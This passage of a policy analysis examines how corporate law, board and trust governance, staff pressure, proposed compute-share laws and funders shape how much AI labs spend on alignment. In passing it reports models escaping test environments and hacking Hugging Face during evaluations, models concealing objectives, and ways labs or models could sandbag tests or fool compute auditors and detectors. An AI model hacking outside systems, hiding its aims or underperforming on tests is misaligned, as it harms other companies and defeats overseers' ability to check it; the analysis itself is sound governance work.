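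Delaware law also does not require directors to consider harm to the wider economy. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta stockholder argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so Meta's directors should consider the damage Meta does to the others. The court dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company. Most of the loss from an AI catastrophe would fall outside the company that caused it, so this rule excludes much of the reason for ordering a shift to alignment.

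The business judgment rule protects a refusal to shift resources as well as it protects a decision to shift them. A stockholder can't win by showing that moving 110 chips would have been wiser.

### The balancing duty and who can enforce it

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance stockholders' returns against wider interests. Under section 365 of the Delaware statute, directors meet their duties in balancing these interests if they are informed and have no conflicting interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" their decision. Directors who order a shift of resources to alignment can therefore say openly that they are giving up some profit to reduce a danger to the public.

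That freedom could matter if the order lowered the share price and attracted a takeover bid. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could consider what a buyer would do with the company, including whether the buyer would return the chips to capability research.

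Directors who reject the shift are nearly as safe. They can conclude that faster progress in medicine or science benefits humanity more than extra alignment work would, and they may well believe it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity." She expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

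Section 365 doesn't give members of the public a right to sue directors for striking the wrong balance, even if a model harmed them. Section 367 allows such suits only by stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less.

Anthropic's listing made it much easier for a shareholder to bring such a case. Figures in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) imply that the company has about 17 billion shares and that each of its seven co-founders owns about 1.4 percent. Before the listing, not even a founder could have sued alone. Now a charity that fears an AI catastrophe could buy $2 million of stock and sue over a refusal to fund alignment. It would probably lose under section 365's lenient test, and an investor who sued Anthropic for spending too much on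 safety would face the same test.

### The duty to watch for danger

In 2015 ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A stockholder sued, and in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it, and warnings that managers received never reached the directors. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring "mission critical" risks, such as food safety at a company that makes only ice cream.

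In 2021, a Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two 737 MAX crashes, and the case settled for $237.5 million. An AI lab whose models can break out of test environments would have trouble arguing that controlling them is less central to its business than aircraft safety is to Boeing's.

But *Marchand* requires directors to set up a reporting system and doesn't say how much the company must spend. Directors who create a safety committee, read its reports and vote against the 20 percent shift have met that part of the duty. They also must not knowingly ignore serious warnings. OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face and Anthropic's unauthorized access to other companies' systems look like such warnings, but a board could respond by tightening network controls without changing the alignment budget.

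The duty is also strongest where the company may be breaking the law. In the *Citigroup* case (2009), a Delaware court refused to hold directors liable for failing to foresee losses on subprime mortgages, which it treated as ordinary business risk. A model that hacks another company raises legal questions as well as commercial ones. The risk that a future model might have hidden aims is harder to fit into the doctrine, though it is the risk alignment researchers most want chips to study.

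### Who chooses the directors

Delaware law would permit an order to shift resources but hardly ever require one, so the outcome depends on the directors' views and on who chooses the directors.

| Company | Legal form | Who elects most of the board | Does the same person run the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | No, but the two boards overlap |
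| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No |
| Alphabet | Ordinary corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through extra votes per share | No |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, through extra votes per share | Yes |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Ordinary corporation | Elon Musk, through majority voting control | Yes |

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta or Elon Musk at SpaceX could probably order the shift quickly. If either refused, the directors could formally overrule him, but he could then replace them. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's rules don't apply to it. Alphabet's founders could change the board if they wanted more alignment work at Google DeepMind. The lab competes with Google's search and cloud businesses for chips, so executives outside it help decide how much computing power it can divide among its projects.

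### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the directors of the company that builds ChatGPT, so it could in principle replace a board that refused an order to shift resources to alignment. But nearly the same people sit on both boards, and directors who had voted against the order at the company would be unlikely to use the Foundation's power to remove themselves. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards OpenAI's restructuring as a loss for the public, found that by September Zico Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to name at least one more such director.

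The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained conditions from OpenAI before they let it restructure in October 2025. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists Delaware's conditions. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models. It can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

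The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) goes further and gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. Neither set of conditions mentions a research budget, a share of compute or a number of alignment staff. The committee clearly has authority over releases, but its authority over the 20 percent order depends on whether dividing compute counts as a safety and security issue. *Not For Private Gain* notes that OpenAI has never published its interpretation of that phrase.

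If the order does count, the directors can't reject it because it would reduce profits, though they could still argue that falling behind would harm the mission. If it is an ordinary budget decision, they may weigh lost profits too. The committee's oversight of "model development" supports the broader reading, since it is hard to judge whether a company develops models safely without asking what resources its alignment team has. But that is a reason to let the committee ask about the team's budget, and the conditions give it no explicit power to set one.

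Control over releases can still shift some chips to alignment work, much as a safety framework can. If the committee won't approve a model until OpenAI has tested it for concealed aims, managers will provide chips for the tests. That requirement gives them no reason to provide chips for slower research.

The California memorandum may offer another route, because it requires the company to give the Foundation, without charge, whatever staff, models and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Read literally, this would let the Foundation ask for chips and engineers to run its own alignment research. A demand for 110 of every 1,000 chips would probably be hard to justify as reasonable, but a smaller program, or a few full-time staff for the safety committee, would be easy to defend. Not For Private Gain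 found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone specifically to oversee the company, and the committee's members are part-time.

The committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally asked for model delays twice and met no pushback. It caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. This is partial evidence against Weissman's 2025 criticism that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

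But the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so blocking a release would have achieved nothing. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation on 27 June and advised that they didn't need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

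The Delaware attorney general represents the public in OpenAI's case, because the office acts for a nonprofit's beneficiaries and the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are all of humanity. California can also take disputes over its memorandum with OpenAI to court. But the attorneys general can enforce only what OpenAI agreed to, which doesn't include a minimum level of resources for alignment. Anthropic has no nonprofit above it, so section 367 leaves enforcement of its balancing duty to stockholders.

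### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic considered public benefit status inadequate because it lets directors weigh public interests without making them accountable to the public. The company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in it. The trust's power to choose directors began small and grew in stages (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trust can now elect and remove a majority of the board.

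According to Lichtenberg, four of the trust's five seats were filled in October 2026. The trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They may be better at spotting a dishonest executive than at judging whether alignment needs 50 chips or 160.

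Anthropic's trustees couldn't order the shift. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the registration statement denies them authority over strategy and daily management. They can advise, or they can choose directors who favor more alignment work, but waiting for those directors to instruct Amodei is a slow way to change a budget that managers discuss every day.

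The founders hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says these matters include electing the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders keep this vote even if they give away nearly all their stock. The vote would not let them order the shift as stockholders, but they hardly need it to, because Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela is president and chairs the board.

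If most of the founders can't agree how to vote their share, its votes follow those of the public stockholders. Investors who normally can't affect any outcome would then decide the vote, probably during a serious dispute about the company's direction. The share disappears once the founders' joint holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

Anthropic's employees also hold a special class of stock, with votes on a few matters. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, trustees would need the support of much of the staff to impose a large shift that the founders opposed. The trust is probably most useful when the founders are divided or unsure, or when they want a reason to resist commercial pressure.

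### What happens to the order after the vote

A board gets most of its information from managers. Former OpenAI directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to Fortune (2026). Delaware's courts have tried to reduce this problem. The 2023 *McDonald's* decision held that officers, like directors, have a duty to watch for serious warnings in their own areas and report them upward. But an officer may not recognize a warning, or may expect trouble for passing it on.

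Anthropic tells investors that it could lose sight of parts of its own operations because Claude writes much of its code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that it may become less able to measure how aligned its models are, because the models have become better at concealing their objectives. Anthropic's directors could therefore receive a reassuring report from managers who had relied on a misaligned model.

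Managers could also meet much of the board's target by relabelling existing work as alignment. In the invented lab, if they counted the 60 chips used for instruction training, they would have only 50 left to move. To prevent this, the board would have to define alignment in its resolution and have someone outside management report to it on how the lab used the chips. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could do that job if the company let them report directly to the directors.

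Chip and cloud contracts are less of an obstacle to a shift than their size suggests. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future compute and infrastructure leases at $417 billion. A company with such leases generally owes the same rent whether its chips train the next model or test the current one for deception, so moving chips between research teams shouldn't break the contract. Cutting the total number of chips in use is much harder, because the company would still be paying for the idle ones. Taking chips from customers could also break promises about service. As far as contracts are concerned, capability research is therefore the simplest source for the 110 chips, as long as delaying it doesn't leave the company unable to pay its bills.

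Investors without votes can still object by selling their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and makes its stock less attractive to new employees. At the $965 billion valuation Inter Capital uses, a 5 percent fall in Anthropic's share price would erase about $48 billion, ten times the value of the compute the order would redirect in a year. But the price might not fall. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced the training delay in November, and some investors may see alignment work as protection against an expensive accident.

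### Staff who refuse, leave or stay

Employees can force a board to reverse a decision it had the legal authority to make. When OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The 20 percent order would take away 22 percent of the capability teams' compute, and rivals would gladly hire anyone who left over it. A board would need the chief executive to support the order publicly, because few researchers will accept such a loss from directors they have never met.

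Safety staff can use the same pressure in the other direction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* in Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, published the appeal *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

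Employees who leave can speak more freely, work for an evaluator or advise a government, and the company loses scarce skills and some of its reputation for care. The effect depends on how many leave. A lab with 300 safety researchers can replace ten of them, but if 150 left together, it would have to negotiate or do without them.

People who stay keep their access to the strongest models, can object to a bad training plan before it starts, and can argue for chips in meetings that outsiders never hear about. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, in which he repeats his case for staying at the frontier and lists decisions that cost Anthropic business, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons. His argument supports having one careful company at the frontier better than it supports any particular researcher remaining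 there, and it gives no reason to stay on a team that the company ignores.

OpenAI's Superalignment team didn't get the compute it was promised while its members stayed, and OpenAI disbanded the team when its leaders left. If a group of safety researchers said in advance what would make them stay, such as a published share of resources for safety and a date for raising it, they would give executives a reason to act that individual resignations don't. They would have to be willing to leave, though, and a lab that lost half its safety researchers this way could still follow an order to give alignment 160 chips but would have far fewer people able to use them well.

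## Laws that would set a minimum share for safety

Company law almost never forces a lab to give alignment more chips, so some people want a new law that would. In July 2026, employees of frontier labs signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." AI Futures Project counted over 1,000 signers within days, and IFP later put the number above 1,300.

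The signers asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown itself. They didn't specify a share of compute for safety or a level of danger at which anyone would have to act. IFP notes that the request could cover many different policies. That breadth probably made the letter easier to sign, but Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that it also lets opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want. Leicht expects governments to try pacing eventually, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

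### The 70 and 25 percent minimums

AI Futures Project published a much more specific plan in August, after what it says was most of a week's work. A frontier lab would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers. At least another 25 percent would have to go to published safety research or be donated to AI safety nonprofits. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. The customer minimum would slow frontier AI development by itself, but the group also wants some of the freed compute to produce safety research.

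The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if a lab secretly spent all of it on capability research. The government would adjust the rules until the research seemed to improve safety without advancing capabilities much, then raise the minimum towards 25 percent. AI Futures Project wants to pilot a minimum of 5 to 20 percent immediately. It is confident about the full restrictions only from roughly when AI can do all of a lab's software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030.

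The table shows how the rules would work in the invented lab with 1,000 chips. Its last column estimates how long an 18-month program would take, using the formula from Gan's model of racing labs.

| Rule | Customers | Capability research | Safety research | Length of program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 500 | 50 | 18 months |
| 5% minimum for safety | 450 | 500 | 50 | 18 months |
| 70% for customers, 25% for safety | 700 | 50 | 250 | 28 to 33 months |
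| 15% cap on capability research | Lab decides | 150 | Lab decides | 25 months |

The lower figure in the third row allows for capability spillover. AI Futures Project assumes the published safety research would speed up capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

A 5 percent minimum would require no change from this lab except publishing. Anthropic, which probably gives safety between 3 and 4.5 percent of its compute, would have to add roughly $10 million a week on the middle estimate given earlier. A 25 percent minimum would require about $190 million a week in total, nearly seven times what it seems to spend now. Few safety teams could use that much compute well at short notice, and nonprofits receiving donated compute would have the same shortage of experienced supervisors.

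### Publication instead of a judgment about safety

To enforce an ordinary safety minimum, a regulator would have to decide which research counts as safety, which even people inside the labs find hard. Under AI Futures Project's proposal, auditors would instead check whether the lab published the work.

Suppose a lab could spend $10 million of compute developing a training trick that would give it a $50 million advantage over its rivals. If it used its safety compute, it would have to publish the trick, and its rivals could use it for free. The lab would have spent $10 million and gained no advantage. It would do better to run the experiments within its 5 percent for capability research, where it can keep the results secret, and use the safety compute for work it doesn't mind sharing.

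This incentive is weaker if a discovery mainly helps the lab that made it, for instance because it depends on details of that lab's own models. The lab would then lose little by publishing. It could also describe the work in a way that rivals can't easily use, especially since the plan exempts some code from publication, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more, and the auditors, who would see the full records, would have to make sure that any capability progress was still published. The auditors would therefore still have to distinguish safety work from capability work, but only in disputed cases.

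AI Futures Project also seriously considers a version that does not require publication. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the lab would gain by using any capability insights in its own models. The government would then adjust the minimum to account for that gain. This would protect secrets better, but auditors would have to estimate a gain that the lab has a strong incentive to understate.

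### How auditors would check, and how a lab could cheat

According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, auditors must check both that the chips they can see are doing what the lab says and that the lab has no chips they can't see. The second check is necessary under almost any rule, because a lab could comply fully in its declared data centers and train its next model somewhere else.

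*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each lab log every job run on the chips auditors can see, including its owner, chip type, code and data. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into categories. In the longer web version, Dean and Larsen suggest that labs publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the labs say don't advance capabilities. These projects would be chosen at random but weighted by compute, so a lab would be more likely to have to describe a large mislabeled project than a small one.

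A lab could also get around the rule's limit on capability research by disguising some of it as work for customers. A friendly outside company might pay to use the lab's model to generate and grade training data, then sell the data to the lab. The chips would have served a real customer. AI Futures Project would therefore ban frontier labs from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. A lab might also train its models to do badly on the tests that the government uses to set the minimums. Auditors could look for this by briefly training a model on the tested skill to see whether its score jumps, and by having AI systems search the lab's research records for evidence.

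Sensors could catch some hidden training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electrical current a graphics chip drew over 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. A detector that had learned only from idling and inference, the permitted work, flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When Kimpson ran training between inference jobs, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

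The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so auditors would need some way of combining the signals. An operator could also defeat the detector by secretly training a model while the detector was learning what permitted work looks like. The method distinguishes training from inference, but it doesn't distinguish safety research from capability research, because both involve a lot of training and inference.

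Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because labs would then have strong reasons to cheat. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a lab limited to 5 percent for capability research under the August plan could use about 11 percent without anyone noticing. Under a looser limit of 15 percent, the same error would let it reach about 21 percent.

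Larsen and Dean propose a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027, which they estimate would delay the most rapid period of AI progress by about a year. They count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, defend a similarly broad definition, arguing that wrongly restricting a safety project does less damage than wrongly exempting a capability project. If this definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider dropping the exemption for safety work.

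A cap is easier to enforce than a safety minimum, but it doesn't guarantee any resources for alignment. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, capability research falls from 64 percent of compute to 19 percent. The share serving customers rises by 32 points, while research that doesn't advance capabilities gains only 7. If safety work also lost its exemption, a lab would have to fit its alignment research under the same cap as the training of its next model, and alignment could easily end up with less than before.

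Accounting rules can also discourage safety in smaller ways. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) call for standards that close loopholes without penalizing companies for reducing risk. If monitors counted as capability compute, a lab at its limit could free up compute for another experiment by switching some of them off. Larsen and Dean avoid this by putting classifiers that detect misuse in a separate category.

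Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to bank supervisors, would do much of the checking. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. This seems right for compute shares, since METR could announce that Anthropic's safety share had fallen to 2 percent but couldn't make Anthropic raise it.

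Evaluators may also go easy on a company that can replace them. Anthropic's framework for legislation would require companies to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and The Decoder reports that it includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't shop for the most lenient. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than auditors' methods. That is a bigger problem for judging whether a model is dangerous than for counting chip-hours, which gives compute rules an advantage.

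### Waiting for danger before acting

IFP doesn't want the government to set a share now. Under its pacing proposal, the government would only encourage a lab to move compute and staff out of the riskiest automated research after that research crossed a danger threshold. IFP doesn't specify how much of each should go where. Other AI research could continue, and AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

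In the meantime, IFP recommends 23 preparatory measures. These include a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing frontier models, and a data center where outsiders can verify every use of the chips. IFP says policies adopted now should be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. A 5 percent pilot might meet that standard, but a 25 percent safety minimum would not, since it would cost the largest labs billions of dollars a year.

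Waiting until a lab crosses a threshold would leave it little time to train engineers and supervisors. But IFP's plan is compatible with a small minimum share that rises after a threshold, and AI Futures Project also reserves its toughest restrictions for more capable models. The two groups disagree mostly about how much to spend before the danger is clear.

Amodei outlines five principles for legislation in his November essay, and none of them sets a share for safety either:

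- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and the government could block both releases and internal use.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
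- The government would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The last principle could still move resources to alignment. It works like the release conditions in a company's safety framework, except that it would apply before training and the company couldn't waive it. A lab that expected the government to block its next training run would have a reason to fund the alignment work the government wanted. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limiting compute for AI research but prefers blocking training because this gives companies an incentive to build safer technology.

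Lifland thinks compute limits are more promising. If the government only holds up training runs, researchers will keep finding better methods, and the lab can apply them all at once when it gets approval. Lifland also estimates that the 60 to 90 day wait would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. The wait wouldn't give alignment researchers more chips, but in Anthropic's 14-day trial, alignment researchers can use the new model while capability researchers can't, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter post *AI*.

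### Capping the risk and leaving the means to companies

A government could also limit the risk each company may pose and let the company decide how to stay under the limit. In August, AI Futures Project called this its best guess at the ideal system. Several outside groups with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations cause an existential catastrophe in the coming period. The government would average their estimates and require, for example, that each company stay below 1 percent a month.

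This is an enormous risk to permit, as AI Futures Project itself says. US aviation rules allow about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A monthly limit also doesn't cap the total risk. If three companies each ran an independent 1 percent risk every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42 percent over 18 months and 60 percent over 30. A lab that slowed down without lowering its monthly risk would increase the total risk.

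A risk cap has the advantage of rewarding whatever makes a lab safer. If a lab caught its model trying to pass its own goals on to the next model, a risk cap would probably require the lab to withdraw the model until it had a fix, while a minimum share would require nothing new. A risk cap might also lead a lab to accept an AI design that needs ten times the compute but is easier to understand. A lab with good evidence of safety could move quickly, leaving more time for research with capable models later, when AI Futures Project thinks that time is most valuable.

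But the cap may do little for alignment research that takes years. A company that must keep this month's risk low has much more reason to pay for monitors and tighter security than for a theory that might help in three years. AI Futures Project acknowledges this, and adds that companies would press the assessors to call their models safe.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against relying for now on a closely related approach, in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm won't do any. Westover therefore expects auditors to fall back on unprincipled judgments and, under heavy pressure to keep going, to approve dangerous models. A minimum share avoids that problem because an auditor can count chips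 without knowing how to align a superintelligence, but it gives no assurance that the research will work.

### What existing rules require

The European Union comes closest to requiring companies to fund safety. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Under Measure 8.2 of the code's safety and security chapter, companies that sign it commit to giving the people responsible for managing these risks appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and compute.

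The code doesn't set a percentage for "appropriate" resources. A company whose safety teams get 3 percent of its compute could say that this is enough, and the European Commission would have to show otherwise. The resources are also for managing the risks of particular models, so a company could comply without funding any long-term alignment research. Still, the measure gives regulators a reason to ask what a safety team received, and companies that breach the Act can face fines of up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover.

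California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to large developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires them to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It sets no minimum for safety compute or staff. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that New York also requires a published framework. It proposes adding regular risk reports and independent evaluation, but not a minimum share for safety.

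SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its framework. Dean and Larsen therefore suggest that companies put their compute disclosures in their frameworks as a first step. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic probably spends on safety research in six hours, so they want to move the disclosures into financial reports or a stricter law as soon as possible.

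According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. Gan notes that the accord does not set an amount of compute for safety.

Three major proposals were before members of Congress at the start of December, and none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. That last power comes closest to a compute rule, because capping capability research is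 one way to limit growth, but it would not set a minimum share for safety. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, as Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A state might act sooner. AI Futures Project thinks state enforcement could be enough for some of its proposals. Amodei wants any federal law to let states go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses this position in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

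### Objections to a fixed minimum

Relabelling is the most obvious problem with a minimum share, since the invented lab could raise its alignment share from 9 to 42 percent without reassigning any chips. Requiring labs to publish the work they count as safety research would address the worst cases fairly well, because a lab that counted its main training run would have to publish its most valuable methods. The requirement would be less effective for work that a lab would publish anyway, such as routine tests of whether a chatbot gives rude answers. A lab could fill much of a 25 percent minimum with that kind of work and still give few resources to research on hidden aims.

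Requiring publication might also make the research less useful. A team that must publish its code may study an older model to protect secrets in the lab's newest model and training system, and the results may not apply to the newest model. AI Futures Project acknowledges this problem and proposes exceptions and appeals, but every exception makes it easier to hide capability research. The least bad option may be to let a lab keep its code private if auditors can rerun the experiment and the lab publishes the result. Auditors would need enough chips and skill to rerun experiments, which is another reason to start with a small pilot.

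Smaller firms would struggle to pay for logging every job and hosting auditors. Lawmakers can exempt them, as SB 53 largely does, and Parekh notes that Amodei's framework covers only companies at or near the frontier. An exemption wouldn't help a new company that trained a frontier model before it had any customers, because it couldn't spend 70 percent of its compute on serving them. The 70 percent rule would therefore protect established labs from these new rivals unless lawmakers gave such companies time to build up sales. The safety minimum alone wouldn't cause this problem, because a company without customers can still do safety research.

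The objection about China is more serious. AI Futures Project estimates that America leads in capabilities by about four to eight months, but that Chinese labs would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because they learn so much from American models and methods. It argues that the United States could use that time and speed up again if China came close. It adds that if labs have weak security, China may steal the models they are racing to build. These replies support a temporary rule. By Gan's formula, the 70 and 25 percent minimums would delay the frontier by 10 to 15 months, roughly the year that Chinese labs would need. Anyone who thinks alignment needs much longer, as Lifland does, therefore has to rely on an agreement with China. A 5 percent safety minimum would use up very little of the lead but would also achieve much less.

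Companies would probably challenge a strict rule in court. A commenter on AI Futures Project's blog objected that the US Constitution doesn't let a president create a new regulatory system by declaring a national security emergency. Congress could remove that objection by passing a law, and AI Futures Project accepts that some of its proposals may need one. Forcing labs to publish their research could also be challenged, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property for which the government must pay. But Monsanto lost its claim for data it submitted after Congress announced how the government might use and disclose it. A law that covered only future research and told labs in advance what they would have to publish would therefore have a better chance of surviving a challenge than one that forced them to reveal old methods.

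Finally, a government could use the rules to punish a company it disliked. Setting the same percentages for every company leaves less room for this, but officials would still decide which code a lab may keep secret, which auditors it must admit and when the minimum rises. Congress could write the percentages and the dates of any increases into the law and let companies challenge officials' other decisions in court. That would make the rules harder to abuse, but Congress would find it harder to lower the minimum if 25 percent turned out to be far more than alignment researchers could use.

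## How funders choose alignment work and why their money moves slowly

No law sets a minimum for alignment research, so the work done outside the labs depends on funders who choose to support it. Governments, foundations, individual donors and AI companies all pay for some of it. They differ in who sets the priorities, which affects what gets funded and how quickly.

In a government program, politicians set the budget, a ministry or agency chooses the subject, and expert reviewers usually judge the applications. In a foundation, the donors or the board choose the causes and the staff find the grants. The largest foundation in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

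Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, delegates much of the work of choosing grants, though as an individual donor he could decide alone. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how twelve "recommenders" took part in 2025. For each application, a recommender entered a curve estimating how much good each additional dollar would do. Tallinn entered similar curves for how much he wanted to defer to each recommender, and software combined all the curves into proposed grants that he could adjust. The method lets a few enthusiasts fund a group that others would pass over. The six recommenders on the main track proposed only $12,000 for PIBBSS, which studies intelligent behavior in biological and social systems. Three others, on what the fund calls its Freedom Track, proposed $1,002,000, and the fund recommended the total of $1,014,000.

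Executives at an AI company decide what funding to give, just as they decide how to allocate compute. They may still fund work that the company wouldn't do itself. OpenAI writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wants outsiders to explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap."

### Comparing alignment with other causes

A foundation that funds both alignment and malaria prevention needs some way to compare them. Coefficient Giving and many funders influenced by it ask how large a problem is, how neglected it is, and how tractable it is, meaning how much progress extra money would buy. In a simple version,

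benefit of an extra $1 million = (value of solving the problem × share of it that doubling current spending would solve) / current spending in $ millions

The table applies this to two causes, with invented figures.

| | Alignment | A common disease |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving the whole problem | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share that doubling current spending would solve | 2% | 10% |
| Current spending | $500 million | $50 billion |
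| Benefit of an extra $1 million | 0.04 | 0.0002 |

Alignment comes out 200 times better, although the disease is five times more tractable. Most of the advantage comes from how little is spent on alignment, so it shrinks as spending rises. If alignment spending rose to $2 billion and nothing else changed, the advantage would fall to 50 times. It would also fall to roughly that level if the foundation counted the labs' own spending, since Anthropic's safety research alone seems to use about $1.4 billion of compute a year.

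The 2 percent is the weakest number because nobody knows what fraction of the alignment problem another $500 million would solve. With a disease, researchers can count deaths before and after a program. If the true figure were 0.02 percent, funding alignment would be only twice as good as funding work on the disease, and a donor who doubted the size of the danger could reasonably choose the disease work. Two people can use the formula to find which assumption they disagree about, but they can't use it to settle a dispute about tractability.

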